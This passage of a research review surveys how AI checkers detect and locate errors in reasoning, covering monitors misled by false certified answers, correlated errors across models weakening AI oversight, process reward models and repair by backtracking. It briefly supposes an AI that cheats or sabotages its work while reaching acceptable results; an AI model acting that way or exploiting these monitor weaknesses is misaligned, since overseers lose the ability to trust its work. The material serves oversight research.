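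The detection score is the chance that the method rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5. When a model's wrong answers varied between attempts, a measure of disagreement scored between 0.82 and 0.92. When the model gave the same wrong answer every time, the score fell to between 0.36 and 0.54. This failure is expected almost by definition, because there is no disagreement to detect. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the repeated ones, so disagreement may reveal a shrinking share of mistakes as models improve.

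Asking a different model helps if it makes different mistakes. A larger Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which one Qwen model always repeated an error. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are more alike when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that mistakes grow more similar as capability rises, and warns that this could weaken one AI's oversight of another.

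*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that shared mistakes can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. When several of its 15 models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote scored 84.3% and the best model 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. The 87% is not comparable with Tan and colleagues' 9.6%, because it counts only models that were already wrong and had few wrong options to choose from. But agreement between models is still weaker evidence of correctness than it would be if their errors were independent.

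### What a correct answer adds for a checker of reasoning

Yeadon and colleagues tested whether giving a checker the answer makes it better at checking the argument. They took 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, and had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve every question in numbered steps. The researchers planted no errors. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer but contained a false step.

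Eight AI monitors then looked for the first false step. Depending on the condition, they had no reference answer, one that the prompt described as unverified, or one that the prompt certified as correct while warning that a correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning. The averages over all eight monitors were as follows.

| What the monitor saw | Balanced accuracy | Exact localization |
|---|---|---|
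| One step at a time, no answer | 0.614 | 0.196 |
| Whole trace, no answer | 0.637 | 0.261 |
| Whole trace and an unverified answer | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| Whole trace and a certified answer | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| Certified answer only after a first verdict | 0.783 | 0.418 |

The certified answer helped monitors notice errors much more than it helped them locate those errors. The share of flawed traces they missed fell from 38% to 17%, but the share in which they blamed a step after the first error rose from 21% to 35%. Among the flawed traces they flagged, they identified the right step in 45%, up only slightly from 42%. In the formula from the previous section, *d* improved a lot and *l* barely changed. The newly flagged traces may contain harder errors, which would hide some real improvement in *l*.

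The skill score for localization, which corrects for lucky hits, also rose, from 0.199 to 0.306. But this score counts every missed trace as a failure, so most of the gain again comes from noticing more errors. The shift toward later steps would also hurt an overseer who backtracks. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that monitors may work backward from the conclusion, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

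Almost all the improvement in detection came from traces with a wrong answer, where a certified answer raised recall by 0.299 and even weak monitors did very well. Qwen3-32B, which was barely better than chance without the answer, caught 96.2% of these traces with it, against 98.8% for the far stronger Fable 5. On the 24 traces with a correct answer and a hidden error, recall changed by −0.083 (95% confidence interval −0.196 to +0.030), which gives no evidence of a gain and does not establish a loss. Even with the certified answer, the monitors' average balanced accuracy stayed well below the 0.888 of the rule that only compares conclusions.

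The same split appeared when monitors gave a verdict before seeing the answer. After seeing it, they flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer traces that they had previously passed, but only 18.0% of the traces with a hidden error. Some monitors also withdrew correct alarms once they saw that the final answer was right. Even so, committing to a verdict first gave the best localization of any condition, so it is an easy precaution to take when a reference answer is available.

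The result for hidden errors is the least secure part of the study. The lead author had to settle the location of the error in 16 of the 24 traces, and the reference answers were available during labeling, which may have made subtle errors in correct solutions easier to overlook. Most of the 24 errors did little damage. Eight were in abandoned attempts or were repaired later, seven concerned side claims, and seven were slips that did not affect the result. Only two undermined the argument for the answer. In one of those, the task was to count the values below 14 in a physical system. The model wrongly treated two values as identical when they were about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the count was still right.

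An overseer who only wants a correct result could reasonably ignore most of these errors. Yeadon and colleagues care about them because an AI that cheats or sabotages its work may also reach an acceptable result in an unacceptable way. But the errors in the study were ordinary mistakes, not attempts to deceive a monitor.

### When the certified answer is wrong

A second experiment by Yeadon and colleagues gives stronger evidence because it kept each trace the same and changed only the answer certified as correct in the prompt. The researchers gave seven of the eight monitors 82 traces with wrong answers and certified those same wrong answers as correct. The share of traces that monitors flagged was 0.659 lower than when the correct answer was certified and 0.389 lower than when no answer was given, so the false certificate misled the monitors as well as depriving them of the correct answer.

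Monitors even passed traces whose errors they had already located. In 177 cases, a monitor had named the exact step containing the error when it had no reference answer. Monitors passed 55.4% of these traces as sound when given the false certificate, compared with 1.1% when given a true one. Fable 5, one of the stronger monitors, flagged 83.3% of the flawed traces without an answer and 19.2% with the false certificate.

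The researchers also tried the reverse on 50 sound traces, certifying as correct a wrong answer another model had given to the same question. Flagging rose by 0.580. In 82.9% of the new alarms, the monitor placed the error at a step inside the argument instead of at the conclusion. This is worse than an ordinary false alarm for anyone relying on the location, because the monitor identifies a specific step in sound work as the error.

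A monitor can reasonably give weight to an answer it has good reason to trust, but reference answers are sometimes unintentionally wrong. Of the 99 exam questions that Yeadon and colleagues examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically defective. They corrected these answers for the questions they kept, but a developer who used the originals could have rewarded an AI for a mistake and had the monitor approve it.

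Models can also rely too little on a reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told judge models to grade only by agreement with the supplied answer. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, often because it rejected answers that matched the reference but differed from its own. The drop nearly disappeared when the replacement matched the judge's own answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The judges in this study could often answer the questions from memory, whereas the physics problems were hard even for the models that wrote the solutions. Checkers may therefore rely most on a reference answer for problems where they are least able to tell whether it is right.

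### When the place is easier than the verdict

Models checking medical notes seem to show the opposite pattern, in which they find the right place but cannot judge whether it contains an error. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) tested 15 open models on notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. Each note with a planted error was paired with a correct version that differed by one sentence. The models judged every note separately, and succeeded on a pair only if they flagged the flawed note and passed the correct one.

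Flipping a coin for each note would succeed on 25% of pairs. Thirteen of the 15 models did worse on average, and the best reached 28.0%. A strong lean toward either verdict is enough to produce scores this low. For example, a checker that flags 90% of notes at random would succeed on only 9% of pairs. The smallest Gemma model flagged 94.2% of flawed notes and passed 7.2% of sound ones.

The models also had to cite evidence for each verdict. Zhang and Beheshti examined the pairs in which a model had flagged both notes. On the largest English test set, the evidence cited for the flawed note overlapped with the sentence containing the error 69% of the time on average, compared with 12.6% for a sentence picked at random. On the other three sets, the figure ranged from 42% to 87%. In 38% of the failed pairs on the largest set, models cited both the sentence containing the error and its correct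 counterpart in the other note. For example, a model might cite the sentence that names the bacterium whether the name is right or wrong.

This is weaker evidence of localization than the percentages suggest. The planted errors replaced one clinical detail with another, and the sentence with the diagnosis or the bacterium is an obvious one to cite whether or not the note contains an error. Zhang and Beheshti acknowledge that the prominence of these details may explain part of the effect. A model that cites the same sentence in the sound note has shown only that it can find where an error would matter.

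Detection and localization are much more closely linked in answers based on documents. For *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) altered a fact in a set of source passages, for example changing a 48% rise in attendance at basketball games to 35%. AI models answered questions from the altered passages, and three AI judges compared the answers with the original passages. The judges flagged 84.6% of the answers that simply adopted the false claim. When they flagged an answer, they cited one of the altered passages 94.0% to 98.5% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives exact localization of roughly 80%, compared with 26% for the physics monitors without a reference answer.

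The two figures measure slightly different skills. The judges had to name a source passage that contradicted the answer, but several passages often qualified because the researchers had altered every passage that contained the fact. The judges did worse when an answer included both the true and the false claim, flagging only 66.7% of those answers. A human reviewer examined 25 apparent false alarms about answers that had avoided the planted claim, and found that 22 pointed to a different genuine error, two came from faulty labels and one was unclear.

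These cases probably differ in where the evidence of the error is. Suppose the price per pen on the shop's bill is wrong. A checker with the price list notices the error by comparing that line with the list, so detection and localization are the same act, as they are for the document judges. A checker without the list may know that the price is the line most worth checking but be unable to tell whether it is right, like the models reading medical notes. A checker who knows only the correct total can tell that the bill is wrong but not which line is wrong, like the physics monitors with their certified answer.

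The lack of favoritism among the document judges fits this explanation. A judge missed planted errors in its own model's answers about as often as the other two judges did. The difference in recall was −0.5 percentage points (confidence interval −2.7 to +1.7). Lu and colleagues found self-checking least useful when models had to rely on their own knowledge and reasoning. A misconception shared by the judge and the answering model matters less when the judge has the source passages.

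But the studies also used models of different capability. The medical models had at most 70 billion parameters, while the document judges were GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, got 42.3% of pairs right on the one medical test set it was tested on, so capability explains some of the gap in judgment. A better test would give the same medical models a relevant reference text. If missing evidence is what limits them, the text should improve their verdicts more than pointing out the suspicious sentence, which they often cite already.

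## Finding the first wrong step in written reasoning

A checker with no source text to compare against usually has to find an error by reading the argument step by step. A process reward model scores each step, and the first step that scores below a set threshold counts as the first error. What the model learns to treat as an error depends on how the developer gets the step labels for training.

### Labels from human annotators

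Labeling steps takes far more work than checking final answers, so researchers asked early on whether the extra work helped enough to justify it. Uesato and colleagues compared the two in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Feedback on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as feedback on steps. To get sound reasoning as well, they needed step labels or a reward model that imitated those labels.

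PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released in 2023, contains about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in mathematics solutions written by a model. Annotators labeled a step +1 if it was correct and advanced the solution, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it was incorrect, and they stopped after the first incorrect step. In the four-line bill for pens, they would have labeled steps 1 to 3 and left step 4 blank.

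Such labels contain no information about what happens after the first error. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, object that modern reasoning models often notice and repair their earlier mistakes. Their own model estimates two probabilities for each step: *u*, the chance that the step breaks sound reasoning, and *v*, the chance that it repairs unsound reasoning. If *g* is the probability that the reasoning was sound before the step, the probability afterward is

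*g* · (1 − *u*) + (1 − *g*) · *v*

Suppose the shop's agent writes down 10 boxes instead of 12 and corrects this in the next step. If the model puts *u* at 0.9 for the slip, *g* falls from 1 to 0.1. If it then puts *u* at 0.05 and *v* at 0.8 for the correction, *g* rises to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.815. Because each value depends on the one before, an easily obtained label on the final answer also provides some training signal about earlier steps. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K together with such labels, and report an average improvement of 5.6% over an established process reward model in guiding a search for solutions. That test measures whether the scores lead to more correct answers, not whether they locate errors.

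In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had annotators continue to the end of each solution and mark every step that builds on a mistake as wrong, so step 4 of the bill would also count as an error. Labeling 1,860 steps took more than 500 hours, or about 15 minutes per step. The solutions were unusually hard, but the time required helps explain why many developers generate their labels automatically.

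### Labels from repeated completions

The best-known automatic method comes from Math-Shepherd, an early process reward model. The developer cuts a trace off after each step, has a model complete it many times, and counts how many of these completions, called rollouts, reach the known correct answer. A sharp fall in the count suggests that the latest step contains an error. In the example of the bill for pens, 16 rollouts from each point might give these invented results.

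| Rollouts start after | Number reaching 129.60 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 15 of 16 | 94% |
| Step 2 | 15 of 16 | 94% |
| Step 3 (the wrong discount) | 2 of 16 | 13% |
| Step 4 | 0 of 16 | 0% |

A developer who calls a step sound when at least half of the rollouts succeed will correctly place the error at step 3. But two rollouts from step 3 still succeeded, because the model noticed that 1.44 was too small a discount and recalculated it, so a developer who requires only one success will pass step 3 and blame step 4. Under this second rule, more sampling makes the labels worse. If the model repairs the discount one time in eight, the chance of at least one success is 41% with four rollouts and 88% with 16.

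Choosing a better cutoff doesn't fully solve the problem, because a step's success rate doesn't always reflect whether the step is correct. Suppose step 1 read "96 pens, which is nine dozen". This is wrong, since 96 is eight dozen, but no later step uses it, so the success rate would stay at 94%. Conversely, the AI might apply the discount to each pen first and correctly write 1.50 × 0.9 = 1.35. If the model doing the rollouts is bad at multiplying decimals, perhaps only 6 of 16 rollouts would reach 129.60, and the correct step would be labeled wrong.

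Zheng and colleagues object that the labels depend on the model that generates the rollouts, and that a correct final answer does not guarantee correct reasoning. In their ProcessBench data, the share of correct answers reached through at least one wrong step rose from 3.5% on school problems to 51.8% on the hardest competition problems. A stronger model would handle the decimals better, but it would also reach the correct answer from more traces that contain real errors.

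Rollouts also require a known final answer, so they can't be used on most proofs and are little help to a weak overseer who doesn't know the answer. When the answer is known, though, the fall in success may be more useful than a human label. It estimates how much more often a restart works from before the step than from after it, which is close to *r* − *r*₀ in the formula for the value of localization. The error about the nine dozen pens therefore matters little to a developer who wants to restart the work.

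### From ProcessBench to research proofs

When Zheng and colleagues introduced ProcessBench in 2024, general language models simply told to find the first error did better on it than most specialized process reward models. The scores below are F1, which combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors.

| Checker | School problems | Hardest competition problems | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
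| Math-Shepherd, trained on rollout labels | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The two strongest checkers were reasoning models, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that prompted models benefit from reasoning before they judge a step. PRM800K's advantage over rollout labels is less certain than it looks in the table, because the two process reward models started from different base models.

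By 2026, much smaller checkers could nearly match o1-mini. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an F1 of 85.2 for a model with 4 billion parameters. The model was trained on 3,200 examples with labels for outcomes but not individual steps. It reasons in writing before giving a verdict, and training it to judge outcomes also improved its ability to find the first error. But a model can sometimes learn to reach the right verdict without finding the faulty step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a method that uses no correctness labels and outperforms a prompted judge by 8 points on school problems and 14 on one set of olympiad problems.

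Some published scores for process reward models are slightly inflated. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), for example, tested three models that needed a threshold to turn scores into verdicts, and chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on part of ProcessBench itself.

High scores on ProcessBench don't carry over to harder mathematics. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems, most of which required more than a short answer. A process reward model that scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 on these solutions. Weaker checkers failed mainly to detect errors, because they accepted almost every step. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 58.0 on ProcessBench but scored 2.5 here.

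Stronger checkers lost more accuracy when they had to locate the first error. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 89.7% when judging whether a solution contained any error, but 70.6% when naming the first one. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 85.7% to 52.5%. Part of this gap may come from the test. Pandit and colleagues derived the verdict on the whole solution from the checker's labels for every step, but asked for the first error in a separate prompt. A checker could also get credit for rejecting a flawed solution because it objected to the wrong step.

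Newer models had similar difficulty with proofs. For *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts marked the first error in 350 olympiad and 200 university-level proofs, all written by GPT-4o. In the table, "verdict" is the share of all proofs that the checker correctly called sound or flawed. "Verdict and step" is the share for which the checker also located the first error, if there was one.

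| Checker | Olympiad: verdict | Olympiad: verdict and step | University: verdict | University: verdict and step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.3% | 72.3% | 87.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9% | 70.9% | 77.5% | 70.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 89.1% | 71.7% | 77.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.0% | 53.7% | 76.5% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with FaithSieve | 93.7% | 81.4% | 92.5% | 84.5% |

On the olympiad proofs, GPT-5.4 gave the wrong verdict in 11.7% of cases and identified the wrong step as the error in a flawed proof in another 16.0%, so localization caused more of its failures. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrong verdicts were more common than wrong locations on both the olympiad and university proofs. For Opus 4.6, wrong locations were more common on the olympiad proofs and wrong verdicts were more common on the university proofs. Even among leading models, the more common type of failure varied with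 the model and the set of proofs.

FaithSieve, the system in the last row, breaks each step of a proof into smaller inferences. For each inference, it records what the proof has established so far and what it still has to show. A language model picks out the earliest suspicious inferences and turns each into an explicit claim. Where possible, the system then translates the claim into the language of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and tries to prove either the claim or its opposite. If it can't prove either one in time, it treats the result as inconclusive rather than as an error.

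The smaller units matter because a powerful prover can skip over a mistake. If a proof goes from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c*, a formal proof that *a* implies *c* does not show that either inference is valid. The translation can also go wrong, for instance by dropping an assumption, so FaithSieve first checks that the formal claim means the same as the original. When Wang, Wu and colleagues relaxed this check, accuracy with GPT-5.4 on the olympiad proofs fell from 81.4% to 70.9%, slightly below GPT-5.4 alone.

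Which part of the system helped most depended on the model. Reviewing small inferences in ordinary language, without Lean, raised the small Qwen model from 53.7% to 71.1%, and the full system raised it to 74.0%. For GPT-5.4, the same review added about one point and the full system about nine. A weak checker may therefore gain most from having the work split into pieces it can judge, while a strong one needs evidence it can't get by reading.

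Tests on research-level proofs are still small. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found that an ordinary check of the whole proof identified the errors in 8 of 10 invalid proofs, with a confidence interval of about 44% to 97%. The checker failed when a proof presented false mathematics in a rigorous form and the model did not know the field. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) offers a test based on referee reports on AI solutions to problems from mathematicians' own research. Its 13 flawed proofs contain 24 errors, so a checker that stops at the first error in each proof would leave 11 for the author to find.

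Most of this work concerns mathematics. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,595 solutions to problems in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Both process reward models and prompted models found errors much less reliably in these solutions than in mathematics. Process reward models tended to miss errors, while prompted models were more likely to mark sound steps as wrong. Most of the process reward models had been trained only on mathematics, so their poor results are not surprising. Nearly two thirds of the errors were conclusions that did not follow, and fewer than a tenth were miscalculations.

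### Why checkers name the wrong step

Seeing a correct solution helps models locate errors less than one might expect. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) asked models to find the first wrong step in solutions that were all wrong. The models did not have to judge whether there was an error, so the test measures only localization. The table gives exact accuracy on solutions from PRM800K, where choosing a step at random would succeed 9.5% of the time.

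| Model | No solution to compare | Reference solution | Reference rewritten to follow the flawed solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

A reference solution can be hard to use for finding an error because the student may have solved the problem a different way. In one example, the reference had three steps and the student's solution had six, and no intermediate values matched until the student's fourth step. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each model rewrite the reference to follow the student's method, keeping the student's steps except where they needed correcting. The first difference between the student's solution and this corrected version then pointed to the error. This helped most models, but even the best failed to find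 the first wrong step almost half the time.

It failed for Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model built to solve mathematics problems. When rewriting a student's solution, the model often left the first mistake in place and changed later steps to reach the reference answer, even though it could solve the same problems by itself. Across all the models, being able to solve a problem was only weakly related to finding the error in someone else's attempt. The models date from 2024, and stronger ones would probably score higher.

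The type of error also mattered. When the student had misunderstood the question, models tended to place the error much too late. This makes sense, because every step after a misreading can be reasonable in itself.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that checkers that read forward through the reasoning often flag a visible symptom of an error instead of the step where it began. For example, a medical argument might assume early on that a patient's chest pain comes from the stomach. This may look plausible until a later step recommends antacids despite an abnormal heart reading. A checker that tests only whether each step follows from the previous ones will probably object to the antacids rather than to the early assumption.

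PRO also checks whether each step gives a valid basis for the next. If a step seems justified by what precedes it but doesn't support what follows, the method examines that passage in smaller pieces. It then lists up to five possible origins of the inconsistency, rewrites each one and tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency. On artificial arithmetic problems, PRO did about as well as a forward-reading method when the chain of calculations was short (98.4% against 99.4%) and clearly better on the longest chains (56.5% against 46.6%). This fits the argument, since errors in longer chains can affect more steps before anyone notices them.

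On school mathematics, error localization improved by zero to six percentage points. The gains were larger on medical reasoning with planted errors, where PRO raised exact localization for Llama 3.3 70B from 12.4% to 27.1% and left accuracy on sound traces almost unchanged. For Qwen2.5-32B, localization rose from 27.6% to 40.0%, but accuracy on sound traces fell from 81.8% to 71.1%, so part of that gain may come from flagging errors more often. These results support the proposed explanation only indirectly, because they come from comparing methods, not from counting how often a checker named a symptom.

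In another experiment, judges tended to blame a step before the wrong one. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 solutions from PRM800K in which every step was correct. They had a language model replace one step in each with a plausible but illogical version, then asked three judges to find it.

| Judge | Flawed solutions flagged | Right step named | Sound solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
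| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

Mittal and Arike conclude that noticing an error is much easier than locating it. The last column makes this less clear, because a judge that objects to half of all sound solutions will also object to sound steps in flawed ones. The second column counts such an objection as a successful detection, even if the judge never noticed the planted error. Some of the apparent gap between detection and localization therefore reflects failures to detect the error.

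False alarms may also explain why the guesses were early. The planted step was usually somewhat past the middle, so more sound steps came before it than after it. The steps after it were the original, correct ones, so the mistake did not spread as a natural error would, and there were few later symptoms that a checker could flag instead.

Judging one step at a time reduced false alarms but did not eliminate them. When o4-mini was shown the solution only up to a chosen step and asked whether that step followed, it caught 92.0% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10.4% of sound steps. If these false alarms were independent, a sound 13-step solution would have about a 76% chance of at least one. This may be one reason the physics monitors of Yeadon and colleagues did worse when they saw one step at a time.

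A missing step is even harder to find than a wrong one, because no written step contains the error. Mittal and Arike removed 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution and asked the judges to rate its completeness from 0 to 4. The average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3. GPT-4.1's average rating was 2.2 when it could see which steps were missing.

### What a located error adds to training

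Developers commonly train reasoning models by having them attempt a problem several times and rewarding the attempts that reach the correct answer. GRPO, a widely used version, compares each attempt's reward with the group's average and gives every part of the attempt the same credit. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing from them.

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) uses the location of the error to assign credit more precisely. The model generates attempts until one fails, then identifies the first wrong step in the failed attempt. It next generates four new continuations from just before that step. Training uses only the new text from these continuations, plus four ordinary attempts from the beginning.

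In the bill example, the model would keep steps 1 and 2 and write four new endings. Suppose three reach 129.60 and one does not, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives a credit of +0.58 for each success and −1.73 for the failure. Since the four endings share their first two steps, the difference in reward must come from what the model wrote afterward.

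Samanta and colleagues also calculate how much a perfect locator could help in theory. Suppose only a share *p* of the possible reset points in training offer a real chance to do better. Compared with random resets, a locator that always finds such points reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 1/*p*² and raises the guaranteed improvement per update by a factor of 1/(2*p*). If one point in ten is worth returning to, training needs a hundredth as many samples and the guaranteed improvement is five times as large. These are ratios between mathematical guarantees for a single update, and actual training may gain much less.

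The experiments used two open models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and 400 olympiad problems for training. The new method had the best result on seven of ten tests for the larger model and on six for the smaller one. It did not help on olympiad problems like those in the training set, where the larger model scored 26.0% before training, 25.0% after GRPO and 25.5% after the new method. The gains were mostly on other subjects. In physics, the larger model scored 26.9% after GRPO, 39.8% after training with random resets and 45.5% when it located the errors itself, so random resets account for most of that improvement. The results varied by more than ten points between training runs.

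A programming experiment gives clearer evidence that the location matters. With the same number of attempts per problem, the smaller model reached a given pass rate two to three times faster when it chose the reset points than with random resets or GRPO, and its final pass rate was also higher. Random resets did no better than GRPO. The evaluation reused the training problems with different test cases, so it does not show how well the gain carries over to new problems.

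Claude Opus 4.5 independently located the errors in the programming attempts, which averaged about 17 steps. Only about half of the model's reset points were early enough to remove the error Claude identified. When they did, at least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases, compared with 16.3% when the retained text still contained the error. Some of this difference may arise because errors that are easy to locate are also easier to fix.

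Samanta and colleagues call localization the active bottleneck in their method, but if those two success rates stayed the same, resetting early enough every time would raise the overall rate only from about 22% to 29%. In the other 71% of cases, the model would still fail four times in a row, even when starting from text with no identified error.

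## Repairing an error once its place is known

Knowing where an error is helps with some kinds of repair more than others. In the bill for pens, the overseer can resample by discarding everything from step 3 onward and having the AI write it again. The overseer can also have the AI edit in place by handing back the whole bill with step 3 marked and asking for a corrected version. But if the AI misunderstood the question, there may be no wrong step to mark. Suppose the customer had asked how much the discount would save, and the AI instead correctly calculated a price of 129.60. Every line is true, so there is no line to restart from, and the AI has to reread the question.

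The well-known claim that models can repair errors once they know the location rests on an experiment with resampling.

### The study behind the claim

Tyen and colleagues wanted to know why language models so often made their answers worse when asked to correct them. They collected 2,186 traces that Google's PaLM 2 had written on five kinds of puzzle: sorting words, tracking objects that change places, deducing an order from clues, multistep arithmetic and closing nested brackets. In one trace, the model had to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". The first three steps were correct, but the fourth left "hypochlorite" out of the combined order. The final answer still listed all four words correctly.

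At least three annotators without special expertise looked for the first mistake in each trace, except for the bracket puzzles, which a program labeled. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.979 and 0.998. The best of five language models, GPT-4, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly identified that there was none, in 52.87% of cases on average.

That average combines very different results from different ways of asking. GPT-4 did best overall when it gave a plain yes or no for each step. When it reasoned in writing before each verdict, its accuracy rose from 65% to 91% on the shuffled objects but fell from 68% to 10% on logical deduction. Across the models, the more elaborate methods did considerably worse on traces without a mistake. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each additional judgment is another chance for a false alarm.

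The models also had trouble detecting wrong answers. Tyen and colleagues used the same verdicts to predict whether a trace's final answer was wrong. GPT-4's step-by-step verdicts scored between 76 and 86 on their measure, depending on the puzzle, while calling every answer wrong would have scored 78.

### Backtracking from the true location

To test repair separately, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the annotated location of its own mistakes. The procedure had five steps.

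1. The model writes a trace with the randomness in its word choice turned off.
2. The experimenter looks up the first wrong step. If there is none, the trace stays as it is.
3. The model keeps everything before that step and writes the step again, this time with randomness turned on.
4. Because the new step is often identical to the old one, the model produces up to eight versions, and the procedure picks one that differs.
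5. The model writes the rest of the trace from the new step, with randomness off again.

In the bill example, the model would rewrite step 3 until it differed from the original. The new discount might be the correct 14.40 or another wrong number. The model gets no explanation of its mistake, and the prompt doesn't mention that there was one.

For comparison, the researchers also ran the procedure from randomly chosen locations.

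| Puzzle | Average steps | Wrong answers fixed: true location | Wrong answers fixed: random location | Right answers broken: true location | Right answers broken: random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 23.53% | 11.76% | 11.11% | 15.56% |
| Shuffled objects | 5.4 | 43.92% | 20.39% | 6.67% | 6.67% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.86% | 21.57% | 11.43% | 13.33% |
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.04% | 10.59% | 0% | 8.89% |
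| Brackets | 24.5 | 18.06% | 5.16% | 6.82% | 15.91% |

Repairs at the true error location fixed between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many wrong answers as repairs at a random location. The ratio was largest on the longest traces, where a random choice rarely lands on the right step.

But "can correct" is a generous description of these results. Even when the model was given the exact location of the error, most wrong answers stayed wrong on every puzzle, from 56% on the shuffled objects to 82% on arithmetic and brackets. Perfect repair would then have corrected far more additional answers than knowing the location had. Tyen and colleagues did design the procedure as a simple baseline with a single round of repair, though, and a better method might have fixed more.

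Backtracking from a true mistake can also ruin a right answer. In the word-sorting trace, the fourth step was wrong but the model recovered by itself, and rewriting that step might have led it to a wrong answer. How much this matters depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on the shuffled objects task, backtracking would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. At the same rates of fixing wrong answers and ruining right ones, backtracking stops helping at an accuracy of about 87%. This assumes that a better model's right answers contain mistaken steps just as often, which seems unlikely, so the harm to strong models may be smaller.

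Real overseers don't know the true location, so the researchers also simulated locators that were right only some of the time. On most puzzles, the share of wrong answers fixed exceeded the share of right answers broken once the locator was right about 60–70% of the time. Equal shares leave overall accuracy unchanged only when half of the answers are wrong, so this threshold isn't always the point where accuracy starts to improve. The threshold also depends on what the locator does when it is mistaken. In the table above, even random locations fixed a larger share than they broke on three of the five puzzles.

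No locator in the study came close to this level on all the puzzles. A smaller PaLM 2 model, trained on four puzzles and tested on the fifth, correctly located between 6% and 38% of mistakes. It beat the larger model on four of the five puzzles when the larger model had to name the step in a single answer, but on only three when the larger model used its best way of answering.

Tyen and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles are artificial. They chose tasks on which PaLM 2 did badly, mistakes were unambiguous and annotators needed no expertise. Each step is a small mechanical operation that the model can often perform, so a mistake may be a slip that a second try has a good chance of fixing. If a proof fails because the model doesn't know the right theorem, the model may have nothing better to write in place of the wrong step. The puzzles also make human overseers look unusually good at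 locating errors. In the physics solutions described earlier, pairs of annotators agreed on the exact step containing the error in only 43% of cases.

### When the model finds its own mistake

A model that could locate its own errors wouldn't need to be told where they are. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* tests whether models can do this, using a method called Thought-ICS. The model writes one "thought" at a time, each a single observation, calculation or deduction. If a check finds the answer wrong, the model rereads its numbered thoughts, names the first faulty one and continues from just before it. This repeats until the answer passes the check, the model can't find a faulty thought or it reaches the limit on rounds.

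The researchers tried this with eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on questions from mathematics, science and everyday knowledge. In the first experiment, an oracle marked each answer right or wrong, so the model only had to locate and repair errors. The text it kept was free of errors in 60–80% of cases. When models instead wrote free text and quoted the passage they identified as wrong, the figure was 30–45%, because they tended to pick passages too late in the text.

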